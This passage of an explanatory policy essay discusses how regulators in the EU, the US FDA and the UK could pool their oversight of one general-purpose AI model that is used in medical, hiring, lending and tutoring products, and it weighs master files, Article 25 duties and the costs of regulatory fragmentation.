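The main change is that one authority can look at several products together. If the AI Office found that the CV screener marked down people over 40, it could ask the developer whether the loan assistant did the same. The AI Office can also demand access to systems, inspect premises and question staff, and it can end an investigation by making the developer's promises legally binding. If the developer promised to correct the bias in Alder's weights, the correction could also affect the symptom checker, which the AI Office doesn't supervise.

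The AI Office may be slow to hear about problems that arise in use. A national authority might be the first to learn, for example, that recruiters were approving rankings without reading them. If the authority suspects that the developer has broken the Act, it can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The regulation requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process.

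The AI Office can enforce the Act's bans and some transparency rules, but not yet the high-risk duties. Once those apply, a developer that sells several products itself will have a reason to build one set of tests and records that satisfies the AI Office for all of them. The developer would then partly be following the strictest rule everywhere, though its products would still need to behave differently where the duties differ. If the AI Office proved tougher than national authorities, the developer could sell through independent firms instead.

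### One confidential file at the FDA

A health company that builds on Alder has to show the FDA that its symptom checker is safe, but it may know little about how the developer trained Alder. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests a "Foundation Model Device Master File" to fill that gap. It would work like this:

1. Alder's developer sends the FDA confidential information about the model.
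2. The health company gets the developer's permission to cite the file.
3. The health company tests its finished symptom checker and submits the results, with a reference to the file.
4. FDA reviewers read the test results and the file together.
5. The FDA decides whether the health company may sell the symptom checker.

Hall Render says the file might include Alder's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results on medical benchmarks and for different groups of patients, and the developer's commitments about updates. The health company wouldn't need to see any of this. The file wouldn't clear Alder for medical use, so the health company would still have to prove its own product is safe.

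Drug regulation offers a precedent. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that the maker of a gel capsule may want to keep its recipe secret, but the FDA needs it to assess a drug that comes in the capsule. Alder is harder than a capsule to describe in a file, because its behaviour depends on the instructions and data that the health company adds.

The FDA already accepts master files for other device components. According to Innolitics, the agency suggested this route for a model used inside another company's device in its minutes of a 2024 meeting. A developer might therefore be able to file before the FDA adopts any new policy, which could take a long time. Covington notes that the FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that important guidance followed years later.

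The FDA may need Congress to pass legislation before it could adopt the whole package, a question that Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) leaves open. Lenz thinks the suggestions for reviewing devices before sale fit existing processes, but that some controls after sale may need new powers.

### Why developers may not file

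According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". The developer pays for the file, but other companies get most of the benefit. Suppose the file costs Alder's developer 2 a year to prepare and update, and saves each of ten device makers 1 a year on investigating Alder. The companies together save a net 8 a year, but the developer loses 2 unless it can charge for permission to use the file or win customers with it.

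Innolitics thinks a file could help a developer stand out, because device makers would prefer a model that makes clearance easier. That is plausible, but the market may be small for now. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools now sold stay in areas that don't trigger device rules. The makers of those tools have no device submission that could cite a file.

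Developers would also have to hand over some of the information they guard most closely. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on what they disclose publicly. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. The fall overstates how much companies' behaviour changed, because the 2025 edition added measures and companies. A company might also tell a regulator in confidence what it won't publish. Still, the index suggests that the origin of the training data would be one of the hardest entries to obtain.

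A developer's master file may not be entirely confidential. Covington's *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (2025), which discusses drug development, warns prospective filers that some information about drug master files is public. If the FDA published a list of master files for devices, competitors could learn which developers were pursuing medical customers.

The file could also create legal risk. The FDA can consider what a company knows about actual use, so a developer that describes Alder's medical strengths and failures in detail would find it harder to argue later that Alder was never meant for medicine. Nobody has tested this argument against a master file, but a cautious lawyer would raise it.

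Commitments about updates would also be expensive, because developers change and retire models often. A developer could limit the cost by filing for one fixed version of Alder and selling it to device makers, while updating the general model for everyone else. A master file would therefore encourage developers that want medical customers to segment their products. Developers that don't want those customers could choose not to file, which would give device makers a reason to buy elsewhere.

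Under the proposal, information would be shared among device makers but not among regulators. A bank supervisor could use much of the same file, such as the origin of the training data and the list of known failures, but only FDA reviewers would have access to it.

### The EU's duty to help

EU law will make some of this help compulsory. Article 25 of the AI Act covers companies that turn someone else's AI into a high-risk system. The July 2026 amendments spelled out what the original supplier must do for them and added fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties take effect at the same time as the rest of the high-risk rules.

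Suppose Alder's developer sells a general office assistant, and an employer turns it into a CV screener. The employer then becomes the screener's provider, like the Copilot customer. The developer must give the employer enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failures, and let the employer test the system.

The developer owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The exception seems fair to a developer that really doesn't want such customers, since it shouldn't have to support a use it forbade. But it also gives developers a strong incentive to forbid the use in writing. If 20 employers turn the assistant into a screener and each costs the developer 0.5 to help, one sentence in the terms saves it 10 a year. The developer loses revenue only from customers who obey the ban, so it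 profits most when customers ignore it.

Those employers would have a provider's duties but no right to the information they need to meet them. A developer that openly allows hiring uses on conditions, as Anthropic does in its usage policy, could not rely on the exception and would have to help. Article 25 therefore gives developers an incentive to leave high-risk sectors, or to say that they have left.

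A separate rule covers a software firm that buys Alder as a component for its own CV screener. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the two companies must agree in writing on the information, access and other help the software firm needs to comply. The rule has no exception for a supplier that forbids high-risk uses, though the developer could refuse to sell to the firm. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of open general-purpose models. A developer of such a model probably could not sign an agreement with every firm that downloads its weights and builds a high-risk system.

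Legislators could make the Article 25 exception harder to abuse by requiring the developer to take reasonable steps against the forbidden use. They took a similar approach in the same regulation's ban on systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider can break that ban without intending such images if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the provider lacks adequate technical safeguards. Forbidding them in the terms of service would not be enough.

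### Separate regulators that cooperate

Regulators can also work together while keeping their own powers. In the UK, the competition, data protection and communications regulators set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021. The forum is voluntary and can't issue a binding decision on behalf of its members.

In April 2024 the forum opened a one-year pilot called the AI and Digital Hub. A company whose question concerned at least two members could get one informal answer from all of them. The bank could have asked how to explain the loan assistant's refusals in a way that satisfied both the Financial Conduct Authority and the data protection regulator, but the advice would not have bound either regulator.

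The forum also leaves out most of Alder's regulators. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, its equality regulator and England's Department for Education aren't members. The data protection regulator has some interest in all four products, but the forum would not bring together the bodies that judge whether medical advice is safe, whether hiring is fair and whether a tutor suits children.

The UK's clearest example of joint work between regulators concerns Google's plan to stop its Chrome browser from supporting third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people between websites. The change promised more privacy but could have hurt rival advertising companies. The competition regulator investigated, worked with the data protection regulator, and in February 2022 accepted binding commitments from Google. The two regulators had different concerns but supported the same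 set of conditions. Google later abandoned the plan, so the conditions were never tested on the removal of cookies itself. The competition regulator released Google from the commitments in October 2025.

There is little public evidence on whether the forum has made its members' decisions more consistent. Advice and joint papers show that regulators are talking, but a better test would compare their decisions on similar products before and after they began to cooperate. Even close cooperation may not be enough, since *Inconsistent Regulators* found that state and federal bank examiners reached different results when they used the same rating system on the same banks.

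The EU has gone further by giving some regulators a right to each other's information. Under the amended Article 77 of the AI Act, a national equality body that needs documents about the CV screener can request them from the authority that supervises the screener. Where necessary, that authority must ask the provider for documents it doesn't have. The two bodies must also help each other.

This kind of cooperation makes gaming riskier. A company that describes its chatbot to schools as "health education" and tells the device regulator that the chatbot has nothing to do with health can maintain both claims only while the education and device regulators don't talk to each other. Cooperation does much less to discourage honest segmentation, and advice like the Hub's could make segmentation cheaper because companies would learn early what each version needs.

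### The cost of divided regulation

The best evidence for pooling comes from American companies in general. In *Regulatory Fragmentation* (2025), Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova studied what happens when several federal agencies oversee the same issue. They used the full text of the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of rules and notices, to see how work on each topic was divided among agencies, then estimated how much each topic mattered to each company.

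A simple index measures how divided a topic is among agencies. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squares of each agency's share of the documents on that topic. If one agency publishes everything, the index is 0. If one publishes 70% and three others publish 10% each, it is 1 − (0.49 + 0.03) = 0.48. If four agencies publish 25% each, it is 0.75.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that companies facing more fragmented regulation had higher costs and lower productivity, profitability and growth. Fragmentation also discouraged new companies from entering an industry and made small ones more likely to leave. In Alder's case, this suggests that overlapping rules could hurt a small tutoring company more than the developer, which can spread its legal costs over many customers.

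Inconsistency between agencies explained more of the harm than duplicated work did. A master file would save device makers from investigating the same model repeatedly, but it wouldn't stop two regulators from giving a bank incompatible orders. A single supervisor, or regulators that agree on their positions in advance, could do more to prevent such conflicts.

The study measured costs to companies, so it can't show whether the public gained from having several agencies watch the same issue. It also covered only agencies working on a single issue, while Alder's regulators mostly work on different ones, such as medical safety and fair hiring. Merging their assessments would therefore save little duplicated work. The findings apply better where the regulators' questions overlap, as with age bias in lending and hiring.

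### Arguments against a single verdict

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Regulating Multifunctionality* that generative AI can do so many things, with such different risks, that no single detailed rule will suit it. They also doubt that regulators could rely on performance standards, which set a result that every product must reach, because these would be hard to monitor and enforce across so many uses. In the earlier comparison of a tutor and a dosing tool, a single error limit of 2% would let the dangerous dosing tool onto the market, and a limit of 0.002% would keep out nearly every useful tutor.

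Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based regulation, in which companies must find and manage their own risks, and regulators check that they do it well. Under this approach, one authority could usefully run a shared assessment of how Alder's developer tests for faults, warns customers and handles updates, and each sector regulator could then judge how the model is used in its sector. Coglianese and Crum warn that even this kind of oversight takes skilled staff and constant attention, because a company can produce good paperwork without managing its risks well.

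Wang, Selbst and colleagues reach a similar view of regulating general-purpose models. Useful tests are hard to design for a model with so many uses, and its behaviour in a product depends on several companies. A certificate for Alder could also mislead buyers. A bank might treat it as proof that the loan assistant was fair, although nobody had tested Alder with the bank's instructions and data.

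These objections apply much more to a shared verdict than to shared facts. The origin of Alder's training data and the date of its last update are the same whether a clinic or a bank uses the model. Regulators can pool that information and still reach different conclusions about each product.

Separate tests may also catch a fault that a single regulator would miss. Suppose a fault in Alder's weights affects all four products, and each test has a 70% chance of finding it. A single supervisor that tested once would have a 30% chance of missing it. If four regulators tested independently, the chance that all of them missed it would be 0.3<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.8%.

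That advantage mostly disappears if the regulators don't share what they find. If only the employment regulator found the fault, the developer would fix the CV screener, but each of the other products would still have a 30% chance of keeping the fault. If all four shared their findings, the developer would be under pressure to correct Alder itself, and it could still keep separate versions for duties that really differ. The 0.8% figure is too low, though, because regulators that use the same benchmark or rely on the same file from the developer will tend to miss the same faults.
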